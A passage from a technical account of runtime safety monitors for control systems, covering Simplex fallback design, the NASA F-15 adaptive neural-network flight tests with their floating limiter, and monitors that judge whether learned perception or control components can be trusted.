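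The ellipse covers only 34 percent of the permitted combinations of position and speed, and leaves out many safe states. For example, a cart standing still 0.9 metres from the centre is outside the ellipse, yet the fallback would return it to the centre without exceeding 0.6 metres per second. A better choice of *P*, with the same fallback, covers about 78 percent and includes this example, provided that the motor can accelerate the cart at 2.7 metres per second squared.

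Designers leave this choice to a computer, which looks for the ellipsoid with the greatest volume. The volume grows with the determinant of *W* = *P*<sup>−1</sup>. In terms of *W*, the safety limits become *a*<sup>T</sup>*Wa* ≤ 1, and the condition that *V* falls requires (*A* + *BK*)*W* + *W*(*A* + *BK*)<sup>T</sup> to be negative definite. Both conditions are linear in *W*, so they are called linear matrix inequalities. Maximising the logarithm of the determinant under such conditions is a convex problem, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. The computer can choose the fallback controller *K* as well. The product *KW* would then make the second condition nonlinear, so the designer treats it as a single unknown *Y* and recovers *K* = *YW*<sup>−1</sup> afterwards. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how to calculate *K* and *P* together in this way, and reports that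 engineers used the method to design a Simplex system for the automated landing of an F-16.

Foo reports Sha's view that the fallback will not limit the primary controller, because a controller built for performance usually has a smaller stable region than one built for stability. That is plausible for plants that behave almost linearly. For nonlinear plants, a fixed ellipsoid takes little computation to check but is conservative, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). It excludes states that the fallback could handle, and each unnecessary switch that results is a false alarm. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) instead bases the switching decision on the states the plant could reach, calculated while the system runs. Chemical plants may lack a precise model, and Foo notes that engineers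 may then have to map the recovery region by experiment.

### When the fallback has to take over

The plant keeps moving between the monitor's checks, so the system has to switch to the simple controller before the state reaches the edge of the recovery region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to shrink the region by the furthest the state could move between checks and to switch when the state leaves the smaller region.

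A car approaching an obstacle at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second squared, needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and between checks a faulty primary controller could accelerate the car at up to 3 metres per second squared. In that time the car would cover 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.015 metres and reach 10.3 metres per second. It would then need 10.3² / (2 × 5) = 10.609 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over once the gap falls to 1.015 + 10.609 = 11.624 metres, or about 11.6 metres. If the threshold were 10 metres, a car just outside it at one check could be about 9 metres from the obstacle at the next and need 10.6 metres to stop.

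The margin depends heavily on the length of the cycle. With a hundred checks a second, the handover distance falls to about 10.2 metres, and with one check a second it rises to 28.4. Sensor errors and the time the brakes take to engage would increase the distance further.

This rule ignores the primary controller's command and assumes the worst case. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead checks where the command would lead one step ahead, as the monitor did for the car heading for a wall. If the command is to hold the speed, the primary controller can keep control until the gap is 11 metres. That is 0.6 metres closer than the worst-case rule allows, but it is safe only if the car follows the command. If the throttle sticks open, the prediction is wrong and only the worst-case margin is large enough.

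### Pendulums, a diving capsule and model cars

The best-known demonstration of Simplex is an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on a small cart. The rod falls unless the cart keeps moving to stay beneath it, so a bad controller fails visibly within moments. Sha and colleagues ran the demonstration on a personal computer and invited audience members to rewrite the control software while the rod was balancing, and to add any bugs they liked. A second demonstration used three computers and also allowed changes to the hardware and system software. Sha and colleagues report that in that setup even an attacker with full administrative control of one computer could not degrade the control of the plant.

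These were demonstrations, not experiments. The 1995 report has no count of the bugs people tried and no measurement of how far the rod swayed. It states that control performance "can only be improved but not degraded", but a recovery region can't guarantee that. A new controller could make the rod wobble badly without leaving the region. Only a separate check on performance, which the 1995 design allowed for, would catch this. Sha later put a pendulum online at the University of Illinois as Telelab, where anyone could submit a controller and watch by video as the system took control back from a bad one.

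In another demonstration, described in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a process that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a prototype for the US Navy in which a capsule rises and sinks in a five-foot water tank as a pump moves air in and out of it. Four redundant control systems each contained a simple and a complex controller. A further safety controller stood by in case the part that chose between commands lost contact with all four systems.

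Crenshaw also supplied one of the few figures, from a laboratory in Illinois where camera-tracked model cars had been colliding because the vision software misreported their locations. Crenshaw rebuilt that software along Simplex lines, and in trials it reported cars correctly at least 99 percent of the time. This figure measures sensing, not collisions. If the software reported ten times a second, an error rate of 1 percent would mean one wrong report every ten seconds. The more useful change may have been that the new software also reported a confidence level for each car's location, so that other components could stop a car whose location was uncertain.

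Sensors were a weak point of the pendulum too. Crenshaw points out that a faulty angle sensor could have brought down the early prototype, because the monitor and both controllers would have used the same wrong angle. According to Crenshaw, a Simplex system protects only against the faults its developers anticipated.

### When the plant itself changes

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects the plant only from faults in the complex controller. The recovery region depends on the matrices *A* and *B*, which describe an undamaged plant. If the cart's motor ran at half strength, the quantity in the example would change at the rate −2*x*<sub>1</sub>² + 4*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. This is positive whenever the cart is moving outwards fast enough, so the state could leave the ellipse even with the fallback in charge. The fallback might still save the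 cart, but the proof would no longer apply.

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extended the architecture to handle some physical damage at the same time as software faults. Its "uncertainty monitor" compares the plant's motion with the motion the model predicts from the command the plant actually received. A large difference means that the plant has changed. Because the prediction uses the actual command, the monitor does not mistake a nonsensical command for damage. The system switches to the fallback when the difference exceeds a threshold or when the state is about to leave the recovery region.

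Wang and colleagues also changed the fallback so that it estimates the disturbance and cancels part of it. They proved that the damaged plant then stays within a fixed distance of an ideal, undamaged one. They shrank the recovery region by that distance, so the plant remains within the original ellipsoid even when it strays from the ideal path.

Wang and colleagues tested the design in simulation, on a simplified model of how an aircraft pitches up and down. In 5,000 runs with different starting states and different moments of damage, the uncertainty monitor detected the damage within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 percent of cases. In another run, the damage caused a disturbance that oscillated 150 times a second, and the monitor raised no alarm because its filter smoothed out the oscillation. They argue that reaching the edge of the recovery region would still trigger the switch in such a case, though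 the aircraft would take much longer to settle.

Another simulation combined both kinds of failure. At 0.25 seconds the primary controller began issuing random commands. The uncertainty monitor correctly ignored them, and the fallback took over at 0.56 seconds, when the state reached the edge of the shrunken region. The fallback returned the aircraft to its steady state despite physical failures at 1 and 2 seconds.

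The proof holds only if the damage stays within limits that designers know in advance. Failures must not follow one another too quickly, and the sensors and actuators must keep working, so the proof does not cover the cart with the weak motor. Preparing for worse damage also shrinks the region, which can vanish if the possible deviation is large enough. Wang and colleagues recovered some of the lost space by preparing three fallback controllers with different regions and activating whichever covered the current state.

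One version of the RSimplex fallback adapts its estimate of the damage as it runs. Designers usually confine online adaptation to the primary controller, but here it is in the fallback, which has to be trusted. Wang and colleagues could justify this because they proved bounds on how far the adapting controller can stray. But this fallback is more complex than the small fixed formula *u* = *Kx*, and by Sha's reliability model that makes it less reliable unless engineers spend more effort verifying it.

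## What happened when a neural network was flown behind a safety monitor?

In 2006 two NASA test pilots flew an F-15 fighter whose control system included a neural network that learned during flight. Engineers on the project, called the Intelligent Flight Control System, wanted to know whether such a network could help a pilot land an aircraft with a jammed or damaged control surface. Pilots have landed some badly damaged aircraft, but *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes these pilots as usually very skilled and very lucky. An adaptive controller might reduce the skill and luck required.

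Engineers had worked on adaptive flight control since the early 1950s, but research declined after the crash of the X-15 rocket plane, according to *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* by Burken, Hanson and colleagues. The F-15 had no mechanical link between the stick and the control surfaces, so the pilot depended entirely on the aircraft's computers.

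### From recording to control

A neural network trained on the ground first flew on this aircraft in 1999. It gave the controller estimates of how strongly the aircraft would respond to each movement of a control surface. Its training data described the aircraft with square engine nozzles, but by then the aircraft had round ones. The aircraft handled poorly in pitch (the up-and-down movement of the nose) during the flights, and engineers discovered the mistake only afterwards.

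When the programme resumed in 2001, engineers left the error in place to see whether a second network could correct it by learning in flight. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes the test flights of summer 2003. The second network learned from live estimates of the aircraft's behaviour, but its output went only to a recorder and the control room. One of the corrected values differed from the original by more than 50 percent. When Williams put the corrections into a simulator, the predicted handling in pitch improved from the second of three standard levels to the first.

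Simplex engineers also ran new programs on live data before letting them control the plant. This kind of test shows what a network would have commanded, but not how it reacts to the results of its own commands.

### How the network learned

The second-generation system, flown in 2006, used a different network and connected it to the controls. When the pilot moved the stick, a reference model calculated how an aircraft with good handling would respond, for example how fast its nose should rise. The controller then used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate how the control surfaces had to move to produce that response. Ordinary feedback corrected part of any remaining error, and the network added a further correction.

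The network was tiny by today's standards. For each axis (pitch, roll and yaw), it multiplied each input by a weight and added the results. The pitch network had seven inputs, including the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the pitch error and signals from the other two axes, so it had only seven weights. They changed according to the rule

*Ẇ* = −*G*(*eB* + *L*|*e*|*W*)

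where *W* is the list of weights, *e* the error signal, *B* the list of inputs and *G* the speed of learning. The first term in the brackets changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. The second, scaled by *L*, pulls the weights back towards zero so that they don't grow too large.

Engineers also set a dead zone, a range of small errors from which the network did not learn. They flew a healthy aircraft fairly hard in the simulator and set the dead zone at 120 percent of the errors they observed. Fixed limits on the weights further restricted the network's authority.

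In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) note that a mathematical proof guarantees that the errors and weights of this type of controller stay bounded. But a bounded error can still be large, and the proof does not establish whether a pilot will find the aircraft easy to fly.

### One experimental computer and four trusted channels

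The network ran on a single research computer with a 400 MHz processor. The aircraft's flight computers had older processors but four redundant channels. They held the rest of the research controller, along with the safety monitors and the conventional control laws, which served as the fallback controller.

*F-15 IFCS*, a presentation by Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, lists the flight computers' control laws as Class A software and the network as Class B, a less strict class. Engineers generated the network's code automatically from diagrams and could change its learning rates and limits through configuration files. Because the two were separate, they could revise the network often without changing the software that kept the aircraft flying.

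Using one research computer made the hardware and software simpler, but there were no other copies to outvote it if it failed. A broken processor, a programming error and bad learning could all reach the flight computers as a wrong correction to the controls. Larson and colleagues considered the worst case to be a "hardover" (called a runaway in this section), a command that moves a control surface rapidly and holds it in its new position.

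The crew and ground staff provided another layer of protection. The crew needed up to 14 switch and button presses to engage the network with a simulated failure, and the control room cleared each selection before they made it. Engineers on the ground watched the network's weights change, and the pilot had three ways to disconnect the system.

### Why fixed limits reacted too late

The first monitor compared the aircraft's motion and flight conditions with fixed limits. For example, the angle of attack had to stay between −4 and 12 degrees, and the altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. The roll rate limit was 75 or 300 degrees per second, depending on the test. If any value left its range, the flight computers disconnected the network and returned to the conventional control laws.

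Larson and colleagues tested this monitor in simulation with a runaway command that pitched the nose up. The monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll runaway, the monitor did not trip, because the sideways acceleration never reached its limit. Larson and colleagues judged both responses unacceptable.

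The pitch result is another example of the car-and-wall problem. The monitor checked whether the aircraft was within its limits at that moment, not whether the conventional control laws could still keep it there. With a lower limit, the monitor would have tripped sooner, but the test programme included 4 g turns, so a limit low enough to stop the runaway might also have blocked ordinary manoeuvres.

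Engineers also tried to monitor the loads on the airframe directly, using a computer model that predicted 45 loads at 20 places, but the model needed more memory than the flight control processor had. The team used it on the ground to decide which manoeuvres were safe to fly and to watch the loads from the control room. Bomben and colleagues concluded afterwards that the model and its inputs would not have been accurate enough for onboard monitoring anyway.

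### The floating limiter

The replacement, called a floating limiter, checked the network's commands before they could affect the aircraft's motion. It had to let the network move the control surfaces at full speed when necessary, but stop a runaway command. It told the two apart by how long a command kept moving in one direction.

The limiter places a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. The window moves to centre on the command, but no faster than a set drift rate. If the command moves quickly in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter holds it at that edge. At this stage, the limiter is a safety filter, a device that reduces an unsafe command but leaves the primary controller in charge.

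When the limiter starts holding the command back, it signals the network to stop learning and starts a persistence counter. If the command returns to the window in time, the counter resets. Otherwise, the flight computers disconnect the network and switch back to the conventional control laws.

For example, Larson and colleagues list the following settings for the pitch axis before any simulated failure:

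- The window extends 52 units from its centre, where a unit is one degree per second squared of angular acceleration.
- The drift rate is 1 unit per second.
- The persistence limit is 0.1 seconds.
- The network's command may never exceed 300 units in either direction.

Suppose a fault makes the network's command jump from zero to 200 units. The limiter passes only 52 to the controller, about a quarter of the faulty command. Over the next tenth of a second, the edge of the window moves to 52.1, and then the limiter disconnects the network. If the command instead switched rapidly between −20 and 20 units, the limiter would pass it unchanged.

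The limit of 300 units is needed because the window would follow a slow error. With a drift rate of 90 units per second, a command that rose by 80 units per second would never reach the edge of the window. But it would reach the 300-unit limit after 3.75 seconds, and the system would disconnect at once.

Engineers used three drift rates during the test. A healthy aircraft needs little correction, so the window could be almost stationary at first, but a sudden failure requires large corrections. For a tail surface stuck in its normal position, the pitch drift rate was 1 unit per second before the failure, 50 during a three-second transition and 90 afterwards. Engineers chose these values in the simulator and varied them with the axis and with the type and size of the failure.

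This arrangement suited an experiment in which the crew chose the failure and knew when it would begin. It would be much harder to use after real damage, because the limiter's settings depended on what had broken, and the network was supposed to adapt without that information.

### Thirty-six signals or six

The monitor grew out of work at West Virginia University. In *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004) first designed a much broader scheme that covered nine categories of problem, including sensor failures, data-bus failures and excessive movement of the control surfaces. During a simulated failure, a yellow warning removed the failure but left the research controller running, while a red warning returned the aircraft to conventional control.

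This scheme calculated its bounds from the recent behaviour of each signal. The upper and lower bounds were *m* ± (*bs* + *c*), where *m* is the signal's average, *s* its standard deviation, *b* a multiplier and *c* a fixed allowance. The red bounds used a different multiplier from the yellow ones. The monitor reacted only after a signal crossed a bound several times within a short period, which reduced false alarms from turbulence and sensor noise.

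For the learning controller, Napolitano and colleagues considered 36 signals. Half described the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual rotation. The other half described the network's outputs, the sums of its weights, the sums of its weight changes, and how fast each of these was changing. In extensive simulations, they found that none of the 36 was redundant, because any of them could be the first to show a problem. One simulated control-surface failure showed up in the network's output but not in the sum of its weights, and another showed up in the sum of its weights but not in its output.

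They nevertheless reduced the set to six signals, the rotation error and the network's output on each of the three axes, to make the monitor simpler and easier to validate. They argued that abnormal situations would still show up in these signals and that tighter settings could make up for slower detection, though with more false alarms.

That choice was reasonable for software that had to be highly reliable, but it meant giving up signals that sometimes provided the earliest warning. The floating limiter also didn't estimate how reliable the network's output was, which confidence measures for online-learning networks try to do.

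### Simulated runaways

Larson and colleagues tested the floating limiter with two kinds of simulated damage. The first applied a multiplier to the movement of the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings that normally turn with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft balanced. At a multiplier of 1 the canards behaved normally, at 0 they stayed still, and at negative values they turned the wrong way and made the aircraft less stable. The second froze one of the two stabilators, the tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control.

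In each case the engineers let the simulated aircraft fly level with the failure, then inserted a runaway command:

| Simulated failure | Floating limiter | Peak vertical acceleration | Peak sideways acceleration | Load on forward fuselage, as a share of the design limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | Off | 11 g | 2.5 g | Over 200% |
| Canard multiplier of −0.5 | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |
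| Left stabilator frozen | Off | 8.5 g | 1.75 g | Over 150% |
| Left stabilator frozen | On | About 2.5 g | Under 0.25 g | Well below 80% |

The pilots had asked that no disconnection change the acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight. Level flight is at 1 g, so a peak of 2.5 g was within the vertical limit.

A runaway during a hard manoeuvre could be worse, so the engineers also simulated rolls, 4 g turns and roll reversals at 3 g. They repeated each manoeuvre with the runaway inserted half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. If a load exceeded 80 percent of the design limit in any run, they did not fly that test unless further analysis showed that the simulation's pre-programmed stick movements were partly to blame. In that case, they repeated the runs with a real pilot's recorded stick movements and flew the test only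 if the loads stayed within 80 percent. The remaining 20 percent allowed for errors in the loads model and uncertainty about the adaptive controller.

These simulations also produced false alarms. In a few cases, the limiter disconnected the network within a few cycles of its engagement or during the manoeuvre, typically because the command exceeded the pitch limiter. This happened with the largest stabilator and canard failures, where an adaptive controller would be most useful. The engineers again solved the problem by replacing the pre-programmed stick movements with recordings of a pilot. The false alarms stopped only because the pilot skilfully compensated for the damaged aircraft's reduced stability.

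### What the pilots found

In the 2006 flights, the two pilots flew with simulated failures, first with the network off and then with it on. In one task they held formation with another aircraft, and in the other they kept a gun sight on an aircraft turning at 3 g. In formation, they flew farther apart than normal in case the system disconnected unexpectedly.

They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, 4 to 6 are Level 2 and 7 to 9 are Level 3. The project's target was an improvement of one level with a simulated failure. These are the ratings for holding a precise position in formation with the left stabilator frozen:

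| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal (trim) position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found no consistent improvement from adaptation. The network generally improved the response in pitch, and in one case it cut the unwanted roll after a pitch command by about 30 percent. But it introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movements and keep the oscillation going. In the gun-sight task with the network on, Pilot A usually found it easier to bring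 the sight onto the target, but Pilot B's ratings became worse on both axes when the stabilator was frozen at −2 degrees.

The pilots were also learning to handle the failures. Pilot A gave the first frozen-stabilator test, with the network off, a rating of 5 and described a "real huge" tendency to oscillate. A failure in one of the control channels ended that flight before the pilot could try the network. On a later flight, again with the network off, Pilot A gave the frozen stabilator a rating of 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the pilot was unconsciously moving the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, which left the network less to correct and changed the errors it learned from. Bomben and colleagues suggested using guest pilots who had not first practised on the smaller failures.

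Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the roll oscillation mainly to one weight in the pitch network, which fed a roll signal into the pitch controls. This weight helped reduce unwanted pitching but also distorted the roll response. In their model, increasing one of the roll network's weights would have restored the normal response. But that weight barely changed, because the errors during the oscillation all fell inside the dead zone, which the engineers had added to prevent needless learning.

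Neither flight report mentions a monitor trip during these oscillations. The fixed limits allowed far more motion than a small oscillation in formation flight would produce. The floating limiter checked for commands that persisted in one direction, but commands in an oscillation keep reversing. The network could therefore make the aircraft hard to fly precisely without issuing any command the monitors would reject.

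Results were better with the canard failure. With a multiplier of −0.5, the network improved the ratings for precise formation flying from 3 to 2 for Pilot A and from 4 to 2 for Pilot B. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* gives later measurements of how close the aircraft was to instability with larger canard failures. At a multiplier of −1.5, the aircraft would have become unstable if the pitch control loop had lost about 18 percent of its strength with the network off, or about 44 percent with it on.

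Despite the improvement, the network's weights did not clearly settle, especially with the larger failures. When the pilot repeated a test that moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed, the network strengthened the control loop further, and one weight reached its fixed limit. Bosworth warned that continued strengthening could eventually set off vibrations in the airframe. The network was designed to reduce tracking errors and had no measure of how close the aircraft was to instability.

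### Did the limiter ever stop a real failure?

The flight results show no runaway command from the network. Bomben and colleagues report that the floating limiter caused no needless disconnections when the pilots flew normally and tripped a few times when they flew aggressively. Bosworth's presentation attributes all the observed safety disconnections to "very aggressive pilot inputs". These trips were probably false alarms, because neither source reports a fault in the network. Napolitano and colleagues had also seen demanding stick movements repeatedly return the aircraft to conventional control in simulation.

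The flights therefore tested whether the limiter would tolerate a working network, and the simulations tested whether it would protect against a broken one. The flight results on false alarms are encouraging, although the reports give no rate per flight hour. When the pilots deliberately disconnected the system during 3 g turns, rolls and rolling reversals, the handover of control caused only mild disturbances. Most of the measured loads stayed below 70 percent of the design limit, but a few on the ailerons reached 84 percent.

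The evidence that the limiter would hold a runaway to 2.5 g comes entirely from simulation. There is some reason to trust the simulator, because its predictions closely matched the aircraft's motion when Larson and colleagues fed it the pilot's recorded stick and pedal movements from a flight with a frozen stabilator. But that flight did not include a runaway. The simulator had also overestimated how much the canard failures would harm the aircraft's handling, so its accuracy varied with the kind of failure.

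The absence of runaways is also weak evidence of how often they might occur. For example, if the network had run for 30 hours without one, the 3/*T* rule would give a 95 percent upper bound on their rate of one in ten hours.

Taking over from the network was easier in these tests than it would have been after real damage. The flight computers created the failures in software, by freezing a healthy stabilator or changing the canards' movement. In Napolitano and colleagues' scheme, returning to the conventional controller also removed the simulated failure. Bomben and colleagues similarly describe disconnection as a transition to the "baseline aircraft", and they avoided larger stabilator failures partly because that transition would have been too abrupt. The conventional control laws therefore took over an undamaged F-15, whereas if a stabilator had really jammed, they would have had to control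 a damaged aircraft without the network.

### Simpler networks

Engineers next revised the network itself. Burken and colleagues found that one of its inputs was the output of the ordinary feedback controller, which was computed from the same errors that drove the learning. The weight on that input therefore tended to grow in one direction, even when the errors were small.

Delay made this worse. The network's corrections took four or five computing cycles, or 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to pass between the research computer and the flight computers. When the pilot moved the stick, the delay caused a brief error, which increased the weight. A larger weight made the controller react more strongly, which could start an oscillation and create more errors to learn from. The delay arose because the network ran on a separate computer, which made the network easier to contain but the aircraft harder to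 control well.

The revised network no longer used that input. One dead zone for each axis replaced the earlier design's total of 23 thresholds. The network learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres, and its weights shrank a little at every step unless errors kept them up. The research computer and its delay stayed the same.

With the stabilator frozen at its trim position, pilots' average rating for precise formation flying (lower is better) was 4 without a network, 5 with the original network and 3 with the revised one. In a side-to-side rolling test, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second without a network to 7 with the revised one. Burken and colleagues say a definitive rating would need more data, but the flight measurements and the pilots' opinions both favoured the revised design.

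NASA then moved its adaptive-control research to an F/A-18 fighter. Bosworth had said in his presentation that one aim for this aircraft was to run the adaptive software on redundant computers, which would protect against a computer failure but not against design errors.

Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared three adaptive designs of different complexity on the F/A-18 in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*. The simplest had one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. With so few numbers, engineers can calculate in advance how the aircraft would respond across the whole range of values learning could produce, which is impractical for a large network. But a controller this small can correct fewer kinds of damage.

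## How can a monitor tell that a learned component is failing?

The first monitor on NASA's F-15 checked the aircraft's motion, and its replacement, the floating limiter, checked the network's commands. Designers can also have a monitor check what goes into the learned component, such as camera images, or what happens inside it, such as changes in a network's weights. Each signal gives a different amount of warning and has its own gaps:

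| Signal | What it can reveal | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the physical system | Movement towards danger, whatever the cause | Last, after the command has taken effect | Faults too fast for the fallback, and errors in measuring the state |
| Proposed command | Extreme, abrupt or stuck commands | Before the command takes effect | Commands that look normal but are wrong for the situation |
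| Inputs | Fog, glare, dirt, sensor faults, unfamiliar surroundings | Before the component has computed anything | Mistakes on ordinary-looking inputs |
| Internal signals | Unusual activity in the network, or learning that fails to settle | During the computation or the learning | Mistakes made while the internal activity looks normal |

A monitor that waits to observe the effect of a command warns late, but it gives the AI the most freedom. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) point out in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that many systems change slowly enough to allow this wait. A monitor that checks commands against fixed rules will also block commands that are unusual because they are better than a conventional controller's.

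Designers can combine several signals. Yuning He and Johann Schumann, in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, studied a simulated unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller steers. Their monitor checks that the estimates don't jump about or freeze and that the image isn't too dark or blurred. It also raises an alarm if the aircraft is well to the right of the line and keeps pointing further right for more than ten seconds.

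Another of its rules allows the system to run only between 9:00 and 14:30. The network's developers had trained it on images taken at 9:00, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that made the tracking fail. A clock is a simple and reliable monitor, but the engineers could write this rule only because they had tested the system at other times of day.

### Measuring confidence in a network that is still learning

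Some of the first monitors of internal signals came from the F-15 project. In the early 2000s Bojan Cukic and colleagues at West Virginia University wanted a way to tell during flight whether an online-learning network was learning well. They studied the kind of network that corrected a pre-trained network's estimates. This kind of network spreads points among the incoming data and moves them until they form a map of the data. When learning goes well, the map fits the data more and more closely.

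In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues measured this fit with four functions modelled on the Lyapunov function of the Simplex design. These functions measure how far the network's map is from the data, rather than how far the plant is from its target, so values falling towards zero mean that learning is converging.

In a simulator, Liu and colleagues locked one of the F-15's tail surfaces or removed half of an aileron five seconds into a run. The functions spiked when the failure occurred, and the network's output deserved little confidence until they settled. They returned almost to zero within about 50 frames (2.5 seconds) with the locked tail surface, but took longer with the damaged aileron.

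A second monitor checked for data unlike those from normal flight. It calculated the smallest sphere containing all 800 data points recorded in 40 seconds of normal flight. If the sphere has centre *a* and radius *R*, a new point *x* counts as novel when ‖*x* − *a*‖² > *R*². Normal flight data do not form a sphere, so the method replaces ordinary distance with a measure of similarity, e<sup>−‖*x*−*y*‖²/*s*²</sup>, which lets the boundary follow their irregular shape. This monitor also gave its highest readings after the failures.

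These tests damaged the aircraft but not the network. The spikes showed that the network was adapting to new data that were hard to fit, as it should after damage. A fallback triggered by such a spike would take over when adaptation was most needed. The tests did not include a network that was learning the wrong thing, for example from a faulty sensor, so they do not show whether the functions can distinguish incorrect learning from difficult learning.

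Other measures estimate how far the network's output can be trusted. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann calculated an error bar around each output, meant to contain the correct value with 95 percent probability. In simulation, the bars widened when a control surface jammed and were widest when the damage brought the aircraft close to instability. In *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, Liu (2005) gave each output a "validity index", which fell where the network had received little data or had not learned enough.

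A switching rule needs a single answer, so Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2006) combined several monitors' outputs into one score in *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems*. They used a variant of Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence that lets a source leave part of its belief undecided. Suppose one monitor assigns 0.6 of its belief to "unstable" and leaves 0.4 undecided, while another assigns 0.5 to "unstable" and leaves 0.5 undecided. In the basic form of the theory, the combined undecided belief is the product of the two undecided shares, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to "unstable", which is more than either monitor assigned alone.

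That increase is justified only if the two monitors are independent sources of evidence. Functions calculated from the same network and data are not independent, so their agreement can make the score look more certain than it should. The group also tried fuzzy rules, which work with degrees of truth. For example, a rule might set confidence to low if one function is high and another is rising. Such rules can allow for overlap between monitors, but engineers have to choose and tune them by hand.

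Neither kind of score is a measured probability of failure, and someone still has to decide how low it may fall before the fallback takes over. The dissertation *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) plots the monitors' sensitivity against their selectivity, because a threshold that catches more instability also produces more false alarms. It also derives a way to predict, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles the network would need to become stable again. A designer could use this prediction to let the network continue if it would settle before the aircraft left the recovery region.

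### When perception supplies the state

The F-15's monitors could rely on gyroscopes and air-data sensors. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) observe that traditional safety monitors check a system's decisions but often assume its estimate of the surroundings is correct. A rule like ELEKTRA's would therefore not protect a self-driving car whose image recogniser failed to detect a person.

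The taxiing aircraft has the same weakness. The rule about drifting to the right uses the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position, so it will not trigger if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centre line.

Laser scanners measure distance without a neural network, but Ferreira and colleagues note that a simple laser reading does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. An emergency brake that stopped for every object would make the car almost unusable. The monitor therefore has to check whether the perception network can be trusted.

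### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The most common approach is to detect inputs unlike the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. A designer can use this as a switching rule, so that the fallback controller takes over when an image is unfamiliar.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject the inputs that the network gets wrong, rather than those that are unfamiliar. A network may correctly classify a brightened photograph even though it never trained on one, and it may mistake a ship for an aeroplane in a photograph much like its training examples.

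To measure the difference, they simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They tested it with two image classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar data. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects the classifier had never learned, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in most cases. It did worse when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the classifier. At one level of brightening, the classifier was still right on 80 percent of the images, so rejecting all of them would discard four correct answers for every error avoided.

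A monitor can test a network more directly by checking its internal signals. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. An image may look normal and produce a confident answer even though the features the network normally relies on are absent from its internal activity. The paper proposes discarding the answer in that case.

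### What the monitors achieve in tests

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the planned approach. The second compares four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third compares activity near the network's output with the activity recorded during correct detections.

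On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, the network was wrong about 20 percent of the time under a strict test of how well it located the runway. Converting their results into shares gives:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 38% |
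| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% |

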